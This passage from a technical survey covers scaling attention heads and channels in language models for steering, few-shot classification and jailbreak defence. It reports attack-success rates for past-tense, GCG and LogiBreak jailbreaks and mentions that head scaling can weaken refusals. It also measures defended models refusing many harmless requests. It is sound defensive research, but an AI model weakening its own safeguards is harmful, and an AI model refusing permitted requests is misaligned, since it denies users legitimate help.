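Redundancy could produce this pattern. If either of two heads can do a job alone, pushing the gates down removes one of them, and the task then depends on the other, which gets the label "facilitating". With another seed, the roles may swap. Each label is correct only given the settings of the other heads. Picking heads from a single run therefore gives one workable set out of several.

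A variant of the method searches for heads that are necessary for one behaviour but not for a similar one. Nam and colleagues fitted a single set of gates to keep performance when the prompt gives worked examples and destroy it when the prompt gives a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth was singular-to-plural conversion, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only from 98% to 92% with examples. Gates fitted to keep instruction-following and destroy learning from examples separated the two abilities less well, because they also cut accuracy with instructions to 21%.

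Because the gates range only from 0 to 1, the method finds heads worth damping or removing. It cannot show whether a head would be more useful with a coefficient outside that range, such as 2 or −1.

### Choosing heads and coefficients together

All three procedures score heads before the edit is chosen. The best heads may depend on the edit, since a head that is useless at a coefficient of 0.5 could be valuable at 3. *ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the heads and the edit together, in a jailbreak defence that computes its coefficients from each input.

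Each head gets a trainable score $s_h$. On every training step, the method adds random noise $\gamma_h$ to each score and selects the $K$ highest totals. The head's output becomes

$$z_h' = \big[1 + m_h\,(c_h - 1)\big]\,z_h,$$

where $m_h$ is 1 for selected heads and 0 for the rest, so unselected heads keep their original output.

The noise is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, so a head whose score is 1 higher than another's ranks above it 73% of the time, and a head whose score is 4 higher does so about 98% of the time. Training therefore samples many sets of heads early on, and the selection varies less as the scores spread apart.

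Hard selection of heads has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually doesn't change which heads are selected. Obidov and colleagues run the model with the hard selection but calculate the gradient as if the mask were $K\,\mathrm{softmax}\big((s+\gamma)/\tau\big)$, which changes smoothly with every score. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly this smooth mask favours the heads with the largest $s+\gamma$.

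Training has three stages:

1. Fit the scaling with every head switched on.
2. Train the scores and the scaling together.
3. Remove the noise, fix the $K$ heads with the highest scores, and refine the scaling for those heads alone.

The formula above shows why the first stage is useful. The derivative of the head's output with respect to $m_h$ is $(c_h-1)z_h$. If every coefficient were still 1, this derivative would be zero for every head, and the scores could not be learned from the heads' outputs.

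Obidov and colleagues compared joint selection with two alternatives on five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using 15 harmful and 15 harmless training prompts. They tested each model on 2,115 harmful prompts covering nine kinds of attack.

| Heads scaled | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen jointly | 96.58% | 97.68% |
| 20%, chosen with ASGuard's circuit method | 94.73% | 97.52% |
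| All | 92.26% | 97.36% |

The undefended models rejected about 71% of attacks. Scaling every head accounts for 21 of the 25 points the full method gains. Selecting heads adds the other four, of which a little under two come from choosing them jointly instead of using the circuit method. Joint selection lowers the share of attacks that get through from 7.7% to 3.4%, so it stops more than half of the attacks that succeed when every head is scaled.

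The comparison is somewhat unfair to the circuit method, which Park and colleagues designed to find about ten heads tied to one attack. Here it was used to select a fifth of all the heads in the model. The test also has no baseline using a random 20% of heads, so it doesn't show how much of the gain over scaling every head comes from choosing heads well and how much from changing fewer of them.

A separate experiment compared joint training, which chooses the heads and fits the coefficients at the same time, with choosing the heads first. The attack rejection rate was 3.9 points higher with joint training when the coefficients depended on the input, and 2.1 points higher when they were fixed.

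Joint selection was also fairly repeatable. Across three random seeds, pairs of runs on the same model shared 71% to 79% of their chosen heads, compared with 20% expected by chance.

### How many heads

Obidov and colleagues also varied the share of heads from 1% to 100%, with 30, 60 and 120 training prompts. The table shows the percentage of attacks rejected, averaged over the five models.

| Heads scaled | 30 prompts | 60 prompts | 120 prompts |
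|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.55 | 81.80 | 85.76 |
| 10% | 93.23 | 97.88 | 98.18 |
| 20% | 96.58 | 98.69 | 99.05 |
| 30% | 96.43 | 98.68 | 99.28 |
| 50% | 95.41 | 97.54 | 98.69 |
| 100% | 92.26 | 95.83 | 96.73 |

Averaged over the three training sizes, models rejected 81.70% of attacks when 1% of heads were scaled and 98.11% when 20% were scaled. They answered slightly more harmless requests with 1% scaled (98.49%) than with 20% (97.24%). Results at 1% varied widely between models, with a standard error of about 8 or 9 points.

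The decline beyond 30% looks like overfitting. Scaling every head gives the method more parameters to fit to the same few examples. It does 4.3 points worse than scaling 20% of heads with 30 prompts, but only 2.3 points worse with 120. If so, selecting heads helps partly because it changes fewer of them, regardless of which ones it picks.

SAMD uses at most ten heads, which is about one per cent of the heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Ten heads were enough for Su and colleagues but not for AttentionSwitch. One likely reason is that AttentionSwitch keeps every coefficient between 0.2 and 5, so it can't reverse a head or multiply it by 10,000, and may need more heads to have the same total effect. Suppressing one concept is also a narrower task than recognising nine kinds of attack while leaving harmless requests alone.

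### A few heads instead of the whole stream

Steering through a small set of heads can also do less unintended damage. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied steering towards six personas, such as "humorous", "evil" and "sycophantic", and found that strong steering of the residual stream made the text incoherent. This damage barely showed up on standard tests. For five of the six personas, MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text no longer made sense.

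To find better places to steer, they ran the same questions with system prompts that did or did not ask for the persona, and took the difference in average activations. In the residual stream, the direction of this difference changed abruptly after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then stayed almost constant. They scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its persona difference with that of the whole attention block. Unlike the cosine used in SAMD, a dot product gives higher scores to heads that write longer vectors, but a cosine version gave a consistent ranking here.

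The same three heads in each model came out on top for every persona. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

They then added persona vectors at five different sites and had GPT-4.1-mini grade the answers from 0 to 100 for persona and for coherence. They compared sites by the average persona score each can reach while coherence stays at 80 or above. When the goal was to make Qwen humorous, this score was 17.8 in the residual stream after the feed-forward block, 28.9 at the output of the whole attention block, and 60.7 at the three heads. Across tests of both adding and removing each persona, the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The Llama exceptions all involved strengthening a harmful trait. For hallucination, for example, the residual stream after the attention block reached 56.3 and the heads reached 38.5.

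Because the output projection is linear, the persona vector for the whole attention block is the sum of the vectors for its heads. Steering at three heads therefore leaves out the contributions of all the others. Given the gap between 28.9 and 60.7, those contributions apparently did more to damage the text than to make it funny.

Izawa and colleagues added vectors to the heads, so their main comparison does not show that multiplying the same heads' outputs would preserve coherence equally well. A multiplier would scale the heads' entire output, including any part unrelated to style. The only multiplier they tested was zero, which deletes a head. When a system prompt specified a persona, deleting high-scoring heads in Qwen's most influential layers sharply reduced the persona's expression and left coherence and MMLU scores steady, while deleting random heads did not reduce it.

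The pattern may not be so tidy elsewhere. In the larger Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Izawa and colleagues found style heads spread over several layers.

### Whether a high score marks a good place to edit

The heads most responsible for a behaviour may not be the best ones to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raises this problem for feed-forward layers and stored facts, but it applies to heads too. A successful edit at some location does not show that the location was necessary, that it was the best choice, or that edits work better where the attribution score is higher.

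Inference-time intervention adds "truthful" vectors to selected attention heads. It selects them by training a simple classifier, or probe, on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this selection method on Alpaca-7B by comparing the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024, with 16 random sets of 16 heads. With the usual truthful-minus-false vectors, the probe-selected heads clearly outperformed the random sets, many of which had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

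Training the edit instead of computing it by recipe removed most of the difference between selected and random heads. Random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to an edit trained across all the heads. Of 24 edits each trained at a single randomly chosen head, five worked as well as the larger edits, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

Wang and Veitch suggest that the original advantage arose because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. A head that barely separates true from false answers gets a noisy vector, so steering with it does little. The same objection applies to part of the evidence from Izawa and colleagues. They found that higher-scoring heads steer more strongly, but a head's score rises with the length of its persona vector, and the steering test adds a multiple of that same vector.

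How far does this result carry over to re-weighting? The trained edit has much more freedom than a multiplier. For a set $S$ of heads in one layer, it adds

$$\Delta r = \langle a, z\rangle\sum_{h\in S} b_h W_{O,h},$$

where $z$ holds the outputs of all the heads in the layer, laid end to end, and $a$ and $b_h$ are learned. Only the sum is restricted to the chosen heads. The strength $\langle a, z\rangle$ can depend on every head in the layer, so even a "single-head" edit can pick up a signal from one head and write through another. It also writes in whatever direction training prefers. A multiplier can use only what the chosen head already writes, which should make the choice of head matter more.

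The controls run by Park and colleagues fit this expectation. Deleting heads, which involves no training, worked several times better on circuit heads than on random ones. When they instead trained a scaling coefficient for each channel, the attack's success rate fell by 29 percentage points with the circuit heads and by 17 with ten random heads. Deleting the circuit heads cut it by 13 points, less than trained scaling of the random heads did. The choice of heads seems to matter less when an edit can learn more, but this comparison spans different models and tasks, and the random result comes from one draw of ten heads.

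Even without any training, a head that looks relevant can be a poor target. Park and colleagues edited the "temporal heads" that earlier work had linked to time-sensitive knowledge, with almost no effect on the past-tense attack. Editing only the heads that best distinguished past from present tense worked less well than editing the full circuit.

Attribution is a reasonable way to narrow the choice of heads when the edit is a single multiplier, particularly one that weakens or removes a head. But it is poor evidence that only the chosen heads would work. Testing that requires fitting the same kind of coefficients, on the same data, to an equal number of random heads, and few studies do this.

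## Setting the coefficients by search, formula or gradient

Once the heads are chosen, a few trials are enough to find a single coefficient shared by all of them, but separate coefficients for each head or channel have to come from a formula or gradient descent.

### Searching for one shared number

Su and colleagues pick a few heads with SAMD and multiply their contributions by the same number $s$. They call this Scalar Attention Module Intervention (SAMI). To suppress concepts that come from a sparse autoencoder, such as "French", they set $s=-1$ without tuning it. This setting cut the share of French questions answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%.

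They compared the untuned multiplier with a steering vector, the sparse autoencoder's direction for "French", whose strength they tuned with a coarse search and then a finer one. At the best strength, 3.98% of replies were still in French, slightly more than with the multiplier. The test checked only the language of each reply, not whether the English replies answered the questions.

Other examples from the same model are a reason to check. With the "dog" heads reversed, the model answered that the animal best known for barking is the hummingbird. With the "San Francisco" heads reversed, it listed New York among Californian cities and described it as a city in another country. Both outputs were fluent but false. French may be an easy case, because English is a good substitute for it, whereas no other animal is a good substitute for a dog.

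Su and colleagues chose a coefficient of 10,000 for amplifying these concepts after a small search. At that strength the model repeats itself, as in its list of Californian cities, but it still writes readable English, probably because Gemma 2 models normalise the attention block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Once the amplified heads dominate that output, increasing the coefficient further changes almost nothing. A coefficient of 10,000 therefore mainly suppresses the other heads in the same layer, which is a less extreme edit than the number suggests. In a model without this normalisation, the same coefficient could make the amplified heads' output far larger than everything else in the residual stream.

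For mathematical reasoning, coefficients much closer to 1 worked best. Su and colleagues scaled five heads by 1.4 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 1.2 in the base version of Gemma-7B. GSM8K scores rose from 84.61% to 85.44% for Llama and from 54.36% to 56.71% for Gemma.

Those gains are small. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so they amount to 11 more correct answers for Llama and 31 more for Gemma. A score near 85% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which is larger than Llama's gain. Using the same questions before and after the edit reduces the noise in the difference, but the size of the reduction depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which Su and colleagues do not report.

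Su and colleagues also identified the reasoning heads using the first 100 GSM8K test questions, without their answers. This overlap with the test data probably matters little, since unlabelled questions show only what the test looks like. A bigger concern is that they report setting the coefficients by grid search but do not say which questions it used. If it used the test questions, the reported gains are the best of several attempts and therefore too high. Suppose five candidate coefficients have no real effect and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 1 point. The best of the five would still score, on average, about 1.2 points above the unedited model's true score.

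Scores on other tests mostly changed little. Scores on common-sense questions changed by less than half a point, and the four changes on programming tests ranged from −1.8 to +1.0 points. The 1.8-point drop was for Llama and is larger than its gain in mathematics, though it too could be due to chance.

SAMI also works on an image classifier. When Su and colleagues gradually moved the coefficient of three heads from 1 to −1, the classifier stopped recognising the chosen label but still recognised most others. SAMI can also weaken a language model's refusals of harmful requests.

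### A formula based on contrasting examples

A shared coefficient treats every dimension, or channel, of every chosen head the same way. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that this is too coarse. In one attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, they steered 32 of the 128 channels one at a time and measured accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Some channels lowered accuracy and others raised it. The best single channel raised accuracy from 70.52% to 74.53%, while steering the whole head with SADI, an earlier method, reached 73.70%. Picking the best of 32 inflates the figure somewhat, but a four-point gain on 3,270 test questions is unlikely to be due to chance. At least in this head, some channels are more useful to steer than others, which the architecture does not guarantee.

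Their method, AUSteer, scales a small number of channels and leaves the rest at 1. It can edit either the attention heads or the feed-forward blocks. It needs pairs of examples, such as a question followed by the right answer and the same question followed by a wrong one. The coefficients come from four steps:

1. For each channel $i$ and each pair $j$, subtract the channel's activation on the wrong example from its activation on the right one. Call the difference $m_i^j$.
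2. Compute $r_i^+$, the share of pairs for which $m_i^j$ is positive, and $r_i^-$, the share for which it is negative.
3. Score each channel by the larger of the two shares, and keep the $k$ channels with the highest scores in the whole model.
4. Multiply each kept channel by

$$c_i=\begin{cases}1+\alpha\, r_i^+ & \text{if } r_i^+>r_i^-,\\[2pt] 1-\alpha\, r_i^- & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is one overall strength for the task.

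Counting signs makes channels in different layers comparable. Activations tend to grow in later layers, so a ranking by average difference would favour late layers for that reason alone.

Feng and colleagues call the steering adaptive because the change to a channel, $(c_i-1)$ times its current activation, varies with the input. This is true of any fixed coefficient, however, and the multiplier $c_i$ does not change from prompt to prompt.

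The formula can reverse an activation's sign, although Feng and colleagues describe the scaling as preserving it. With $\alpha=10$, a channel that is higher on the wrong example in 90% of pairs gets a coefficient of $1-9=-8$, which reverses the channel and makes it eight times as large. Feng and colleagues' best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 8 to 100. Ignoring ties, the larger share is always at least 0.5, so at those values every channel on the second line of the formula gets a coefficient of −3 or lower.

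The formula can also push negative activations in the wrong direction. Suppose a channel is always −3 on right answers and −5 on wrong ones. The difference is always +2, so the formula gives the channel a coefficient above 1. With $\alpha=1$ the coefficient is 2, and an activation of −3 becomes −6, which is past the channel's value on wrong answers. The formula works as intended only for channels that are positive on these examples.

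Despite this, AUSteer performs well. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five tests of common-sense reasoning and mathematics, with at most 100 channels scaled. ITI (inference-time intervention) adds vectors to heads.

| Model | Unedited | ITI | SADI | AUSteer on heads | AUSteer on feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.01 | 58.97 | 59.49 | 59.64 | 61.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 78.21 | 81.17 | 82.05 | 82.83 | 83.96 |
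| Qwen3-8B | 78.64 | 80.16 | 80.80 | 83.21 | 81.50 |

The head version beats SADI by 0.15, 0.78 and 2.41 points. The 0.15-point lead is negligible, since two of the five tests have fewer than 400 questions. On a test of whether replies to provocative prompts stay free of toxic text, the head version is about 3 points ahead of SADI on Llama and Qwen and level with it on Gemma.

The formula still requires a search. Feng and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100 for both $\alpha$ and $k$, separately for each task. The results depend less on this tuning than they appear to. On Llama-2, the feed-forward version averaged 61.03% when the two values were chosen with only 100 validation examples, compared with 61.34% with the full search.

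Most of the gain comes from the choice of channels. When Feng and colleagues gave all the selected channels the same strength in the feed-forward version on Gemma, the average fell only from 83.96% to 83.04%. The selected channels all have high scores, so the formula probably gives them similar strengths. With randomly selected channels, the average was 79.08%, less than a percentage point above the unedited model.

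They also tried addition instead of multiplication, adding to each selected channel its average difference between right and wrong examples. This scored 82.05%, nearly two points below multiplication. Lai, Fraser and Titov found that addition worked better, but they trained their added vectors to suit the task, whereas an average difference is fixed by the examples. Whether multiplying or adding works better seems to depend on how the values are obtained.

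The formula also breaks down when it covers too many channels. On COPA, a test of picking the more plausible cause or effect, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored as follows:

| Channels scaled | 0 | Under 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70.8 | 82.8 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 70.8 | 70.4 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to channels that promote irrelevant words. The formula makes this worse. A channel unrelated to the task will be higher on the right answer in about half the pairs, so $r_i^+$ is about 0.5 and the channel still gets half the maximum strength. With $\alpha=50$, its coefficient would be about 26 or −24, depending on whether $r_i^+$ happens to fall above or below 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from $r_i^+$ before multiplying by $\alpha$ would keep the coefficients of such channels close to 1. Training can do the same without this correction. In the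 jailbreak defence by Obidov and colleagues, which learns its coefficients, adjusting all the heads instead of 20% of them lowered performance by only about four points.

### Gradient descent with three goals

A formula specifies in advance how to turn a measurement into a coefficient. With gradient descent, researchers instead define an objective for what the edited model should do, and the optimization finds coefficients that achieve it. In 2024, Stoehr and colleagues defined such an objective for small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and for artificial prompts such as the one about the capital of Poland.

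They write each coefficient as $1+\beta\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is learned separately for each place in the model and $\beta$ is a switch shared by all of them. The model should prefer the right answer when $\beta=1$ and the wrong one when $\beta=-1$, and it is unchanged when $\beta=0$. A learned $\alpha$ of 0.5 therefore gives a coefficient of 1.5 when $\beta=1$ and 0.5 when $\beta=-1$.

Training maximises a sum of three terms, $E+\lambda_F F+\lambda_M M$. The first measures effectiveness:

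$$E=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big[\max\big(0,\;w_n^+-c_n^++m\big)+\max\big(0,\;c_n^--w_n^-+m\big)\Big].$$

Here $c_n$ and $w_n$ are the model's scores for the correct and wrong answers to prompt $n$, and the superscript gives the sign of $\beta$. Each part is zero once the intended answer's score is higher than the other's by at least the margin $m$. For example, if the correct answer is the intended one and scores 5, the wrong answer scores 7, and the margin is 1, the penalty is 3.

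The second term, faithfulness, discourages changes to the rest of the model's predictions:

$$F=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_n^+\,\|\,p_n\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_n^-\,\|\,p_n\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the edited model's next-token probabilities differ from the original ones and is zero when they are identical. The third term, minimality, is $M=-\sum|\alpha|$, which pushes each $\alpha$ towards zero so that most of the model stays as it was.

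$F$ compares the probabilities of all tokens, including the two answers, so it penalises the change that $E$ rewards. An edit that makes the model switch answers therefore cannot score zero on $F$. Because of this conflict, Stoehr and colleagues trained with many combinations of $\lambda_F$, $\lambda_M$ and $m$ and looked for the best trade-offs.

Scalars and steering vectors were about equally good at combining effectiveness with faithfulness. Scalars were clearly better at combining effectiveness with minimality, where they accounted for about 85% of the best trade-offs. Part of this advantage follows from their size, since a vector in GPT2-XL uses 1,600 numbers wherever a scalar uses one.

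Using fewer numbers also makes the result easier to interpret. When Stoehr and colleagues trained the vectors five times on the same prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, so their directions reveal little about how the model works. The vectors' lengths varied less and indicated much the same tokens as the scalars.

Attribution scores can also serve as coefficients. Stoehr and colleagues used scores from activation patching, which measures how much the output changes when one activation is swapped for its value on another prompt. They set $\alpha$ to these scores and varied only $\beta$. This made the model switch answers, even on a new prompt. Scores based on how directly each activation favours one answer over the other did not work. Scores of any kind need rescaling, unlike learned values, which already have the right scale.

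In two case studies, Stoehr and colleagues fitted scalars to single heads at the last token, instead of to whole attention and feed-forward blocks. In Pythia-1.4b, the heads that stood out overlapped considerably with those found by an attribution method. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had used the same method to find what they call a memory head.

### One learned number per head

In Attention Head Reweighting (AHR), Oikarinen and colleagues fit one number to every head in the model and use it at every token position. The coefficient of head $h$ is $1+\beta_h$, where $\beta_h$ is now learned for each head instead of being a shared switch. AHR has 512 trainable numbers in Llama-3.2-1B, 672 in Llama-3.2-3B, 1,152 in Qwen3-8B and 1,200 in GPT2-XL.

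The task is to assign a text to one of a few categories, given a small number of labelled examples. The obvious way to train would be to show the model one text at a time and make the correct label more probable. Oikarinen and colleagues instead put ten labelled examples into one prompt and train on all ten labels together, which they call in-context fine-tuning. The procedure minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}-\log P\big(y_i\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{i-1},y_{i-1},x_i;\,\beta\big)\;+\;\lambda\Big(\sum_h|\beta_h|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

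where $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ its label and $k=10$. The model has to predict the first label with no examples before it and the tenth with nine. Training therefore rewards coefficients that help the model learn from the examples in its prompt, which is how it will be used. If there are only ten examples in total, each training prompt contains the same ten in a new random order.

The second part of the loss keeps the coefficients close to 1. With $p=1$ it tends to leave many heads exactly unchanged, and with $p=2$ it spreads small changes over many heads. Both settings gave almost the same accuracy on film reviews. The main results use $p=2$, and the analysis of individual heads uses $p=1$.

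In-context fine-tuning matters more than the choice of what to train. On film reviews and phishing links, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for AHR and every other method tested. Without it, no method beat putting the examples in the unmodified model's prompt.

Oikarinen and colleagues also use the training examples to choose the learning rate, the number of training steps and $\lambda$, by five-fold cross-validation. They hold out a fifth of the examples, train on the rest, and repeat until each fifth has been held out once. With ten examples, each round tests on only two, so the choice is noisy. But this method uses no extra labels, so the results are a fairer guide to performance when data is scarce than results from a search over an unspecified set.

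AHR was tested on six tasks: sentiment in film reviews, topics of news articles, emotions in tweets, phishing links, hate speech, and attempts to jailbreak a chatbot. It was mainly compared with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices. AdaLoRA is a variant that distributes the corrections unevenly among the matrices. IA3 learns a multiplier for each channel at several points in the network. All three train at least 200 times as many numbers as AHR. The table shows average accuracy (%) over the six tasks and four models, with ten random draws of the training examples.

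| Training examples | AHR | LoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.95 | 68.27 | 71.22 | 67.88 |
| 20 | 77.69 | 73.62 | 75.55 | 73.14 |
| 30 | 79.83 | 77.32 | 77.47 | 77.83 |
| 50 | 81.34 | 80.70 | 80.03 | 79.81 |
| 100 | 82.68 | 83.05 | 82.70 | 81.27 |

AHR leads by 3.7 points with ten examples, but the lead shrinks as examples are added, and LoRA overtakes it at 100. Like AHR, IA3 only multiplies activations. It has more multipliers than AHR (147,456 in Llama-3.2-1B) but does worse on average at every data size in the table.

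The results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the results for ten examples and adds plain prompting, which puts the ten examples in the prompt and involves no training. Since AHR also includes examples in the prompt, plain prompting is in effect AHR with every coefficient left at 1.

| Model | Plain prompting | AHR | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.5 | 63.7 | 55.7 |
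| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.3 | 74.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 81.8 | 70.2 |

AHR helps the two weaker models and slightly harms the two stronger ones. For both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, plain prompting was better on five of the six tasks. Plain prompting also averages 72.3% over the four models, which is higher than LoRA, AdaLoRA or IA3. Much of AHR's lead with ten examples therefore exists because the other methods made the models worse, and little of it would matter to someone using a stronger model. Even Qwen3-8B is small by the standards of 2026, so it is unclear whether re-weighting would help a leading model given the same ten examples.

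### Why few parameters help with little data and hurt with more

It is tempting to say that AHR cannot overfit because it has so few parameters. But 512 is still far more than ten. For small changes, the amount by which the correct label leads on example $i$ shifts by roughly

$$\Delta_i\approx\sum_h \beta_h\,g_{ih},$$

where $g_{ih}$ is the rate at which that lead changes with $\beta_h$. Ten examples give ten such equations in 512 unknowns, so there are usually many ways to fit all ten labels.

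The protection must come from the limits on AHR's parameters, which can only turn existing heads up or down. If a head already responds to suspicious web addresses, a few examples are enough to show that its weight should increase. LoRA can change what a head attends to and what it writes, so it can also learn to respond to coincidences in the sample, such as a word that appears in three of the five phishing links. The penalty on $\beta$ and training for at most 200 steps restrain AHR further, though the rivals also had a penalty.

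LoRA sometimes failed badly with ten examples. On hate speech with Qwen3-8B, its average accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 83.2% for plain prompting and 50% for random guessing between two labels. Some of the ten runs must have broken the model. AHR scored 82.9% on the same task, and its results varied far less between runs. Better settings for LoRA might have prevented some of these collapses, but ten examples provide little data for choosing settings.

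With more data, accidental patterns stop matching the labels and LoRA's flexibility becomes useful. Between 10 and 100 examples, LoRA gained 14.8 points and AHR gained 7.7. More data doesn't remove AHR's restriction, because if no head writes the information a task requires, no set of multipliers will produce it. Oikarinen and colleagues report that other fine-tuning methods do better from about 300 examples on.

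Results on Llama-3.2-1B support the idea that AHR works by emphasising heads that already do something useful. With 100 examples of phishing links, changing the coefficient of one head raised accuracy by about 2 points, and changing five raised it by about 4. One head in layer 14 received a large positive $\beta_h$ for phishing links but not for the three other tasks. At the end of the prompt, this head attended only to the word "Phishing" where it appeared as a label. Its attention had no clear pattern on the other tasks.

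Two heads in layer 15 received more weight on all four tasks, which suggests that they help the model learn from examples in general. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by setting the coefficients of those two heads by hand and leaving the others at 1. Average accuracy on the four tasks was 70.68% with the original model, 66.81% with the two heads removed and 71.67% with both doubled. Removing the heads lowered accuracy nearly four times as much as doubling them raised it, so amplifying a head may help only a little even when the head is important.

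All of these tasks end in a single label, which suits the method because the edit only has to change which of a few possible words the model favours. In early experiments, Oikarinen and colleagues found AHR more effective on tasks with simple outputs like these. They expect it to work less well on tasks that need fine control over the output, particularly when no head already specialises in them.

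## Side effects and failures of fixed coefficients

A fixed coefficient applies to every prompt, including the many that need no correction. Park and colleagues measured the side effects on four models when they tested ASGuard, their defence against harmful requests reworded in the past tense.

After locating the heads behind the attack by circuit analysis, they freeze the model's weights and train a channel-wise scaling vector for each of those heads. The training minimises

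$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P\big(y_n\mid x_n;\,s\big),$$

where $s$ stands for all the scaling vectors, $x_n$ is a harmful prompt and $y_n$ is a stock refusal such as "I can't provide that information." A final step fine-tunes the model's own weights.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded (%), how often the model refused harmless requests that look harmful (%, measured on OR-Bench-Hard), and the MMLU score.

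| Model | Version | Attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 42 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| | Heads deleted | 29 | 34.7 | 65.2 |
| | Scaling only | 13 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| | Full ASGuard | 8 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 51 | 12.9 | 74.2 |
| | Heads deleted | 41 | 14.6 | 74.0 |
| | Scaling only | 37 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| | Full ASGuard | 8 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
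| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 38 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| | Heads deleted | 34 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| | Scaling only | 26 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| | Full ASGuard | 19 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Original | 28 | 43.5 | 60.5 |
| | Heads deleted | 22 | 45.1 | 60.1 |
| | Scaling only | 17 | 48.8 | 59.5 |
| | Full ASGuard | 9 | 69.2 | 60.6 |

On Llama, scaling cut the attack's success by 29 points but raised over-refusal by 37, so the model refused two thirds of the harmless requests used to measure over-refusal. Its MMLU score also fell by 3.9 points. The trade-off was worse on Qwen, where over-refusal rose by 30 points and attack success fell by only 14. On OLMo, both the side effects and the improvement were small.

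Gemma failed in a different way. It already refused 70.5% of the harmless requests, and scaling hardly changed that, but its MMLU score fell from 72.2 to 50.3. Guessing scores about 25, so the model lost nearly half of its lead over guessing. It also refused fewer openly toxic prompts (91.9%, down from 96.7%), which looks more like general damage than excess caution. Park and colleagues trained Gemma's vectors at a higher learning rate than the other models' vectors, and for five passes through the data instead of three, which may explain some of the damage.

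Deleting the heads did less good and, apart from about a point of over-refusal on Gemma, less harm.

### What the fine-tuning step repaired

In the final step, Park and colleagues train a second, stronger set of scaling vectors. They fine-tune the model's weights on refusals with these vectors attached, then remove the vectors. Because the vectors suppress the vulnerable heads during fine-tuning, the refusals the model learns should not depend on those heads.

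MMLU returned to within 0.2 points of its original value on all four models. Since the finished model contains no scaling, this recovery may come from removing the vectors. Over-refusal, however, stayed at about 67% on Llama and rose well above the scaling-only level on the other three models.

Park and colleagues nevertheless say that ASGuard minimises over-refusal, based on a combined score. This score is the average of the fall in attack success and a robustness score $R$. $R$ is itself the average of three terms: the gain in refusing toxic prompts, the avoidance of new over-refusal, and the closeness of the MMLU score to its original value.

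This formula barely penalises over-refusal. A version of Llama that refused every request but kept its MMLU score would get 100, 0 and 100 on the three terms, giving an $R$ of 66.7. Attack success would fall by 42 points, so the overall score would be 54.3, higher than ASGuard's 52.9.

### Whether constancy is to blame

ASGuard's training loss covers only harmful prompts, and a model that refuses everything minimises it, so nothing in the training discouraged the model from refusing harmless requests. Training an input-dependent coefficient on the same loss would not have discouraged this either. The results therefore don't show that a constant multiplier cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or that a variable multiplier would cure the over-refusal. Stoehr and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues both included a penalty for moving coefficients far from 1, which ASGuard's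 loss also lacks.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no coefficients, also caused over-refusal. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a mixture of 30% past-tense refusals and 70% ordinary chat, attack success fell to 3% and over-refusal rose to 80.3%. With only 5% refusals in the mixture, attack success was 21%, and over-refusal still rose by 22 points to 50.8%. Ordinary chat seldom includes harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, so it provides few examples near the refusal boundary.

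Scaling ten random heads also raised over-refusal, from 28.9% to 43.3%, while attack success fell by 17 points. The side effect evidently doesn't depend on choosing the circuit heads. Over-refusal rose by about 0.8 points for each point of attack success removed, compared with 1.3 for the circuit heads. But this ratio may get worse as attack success approaches zero, so random heads are not necessarily the better choice.

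Using a separate multiplier for each channel probably contributes little to over-refusal. In the input-dependent defence by Obidov and colleagues, switching from one multiplier per head to one per channel raised average over-refusal only from 10.08% to 12.72%.

The full ASGuard model also resisted attacks it was not trained against. GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1% and LogiBreak's from 30% to 15%, although both attacks work mostly through other heads. Park and colleagues interpret this as good generalisation, but a broad increase in refusals would also lower these rates.

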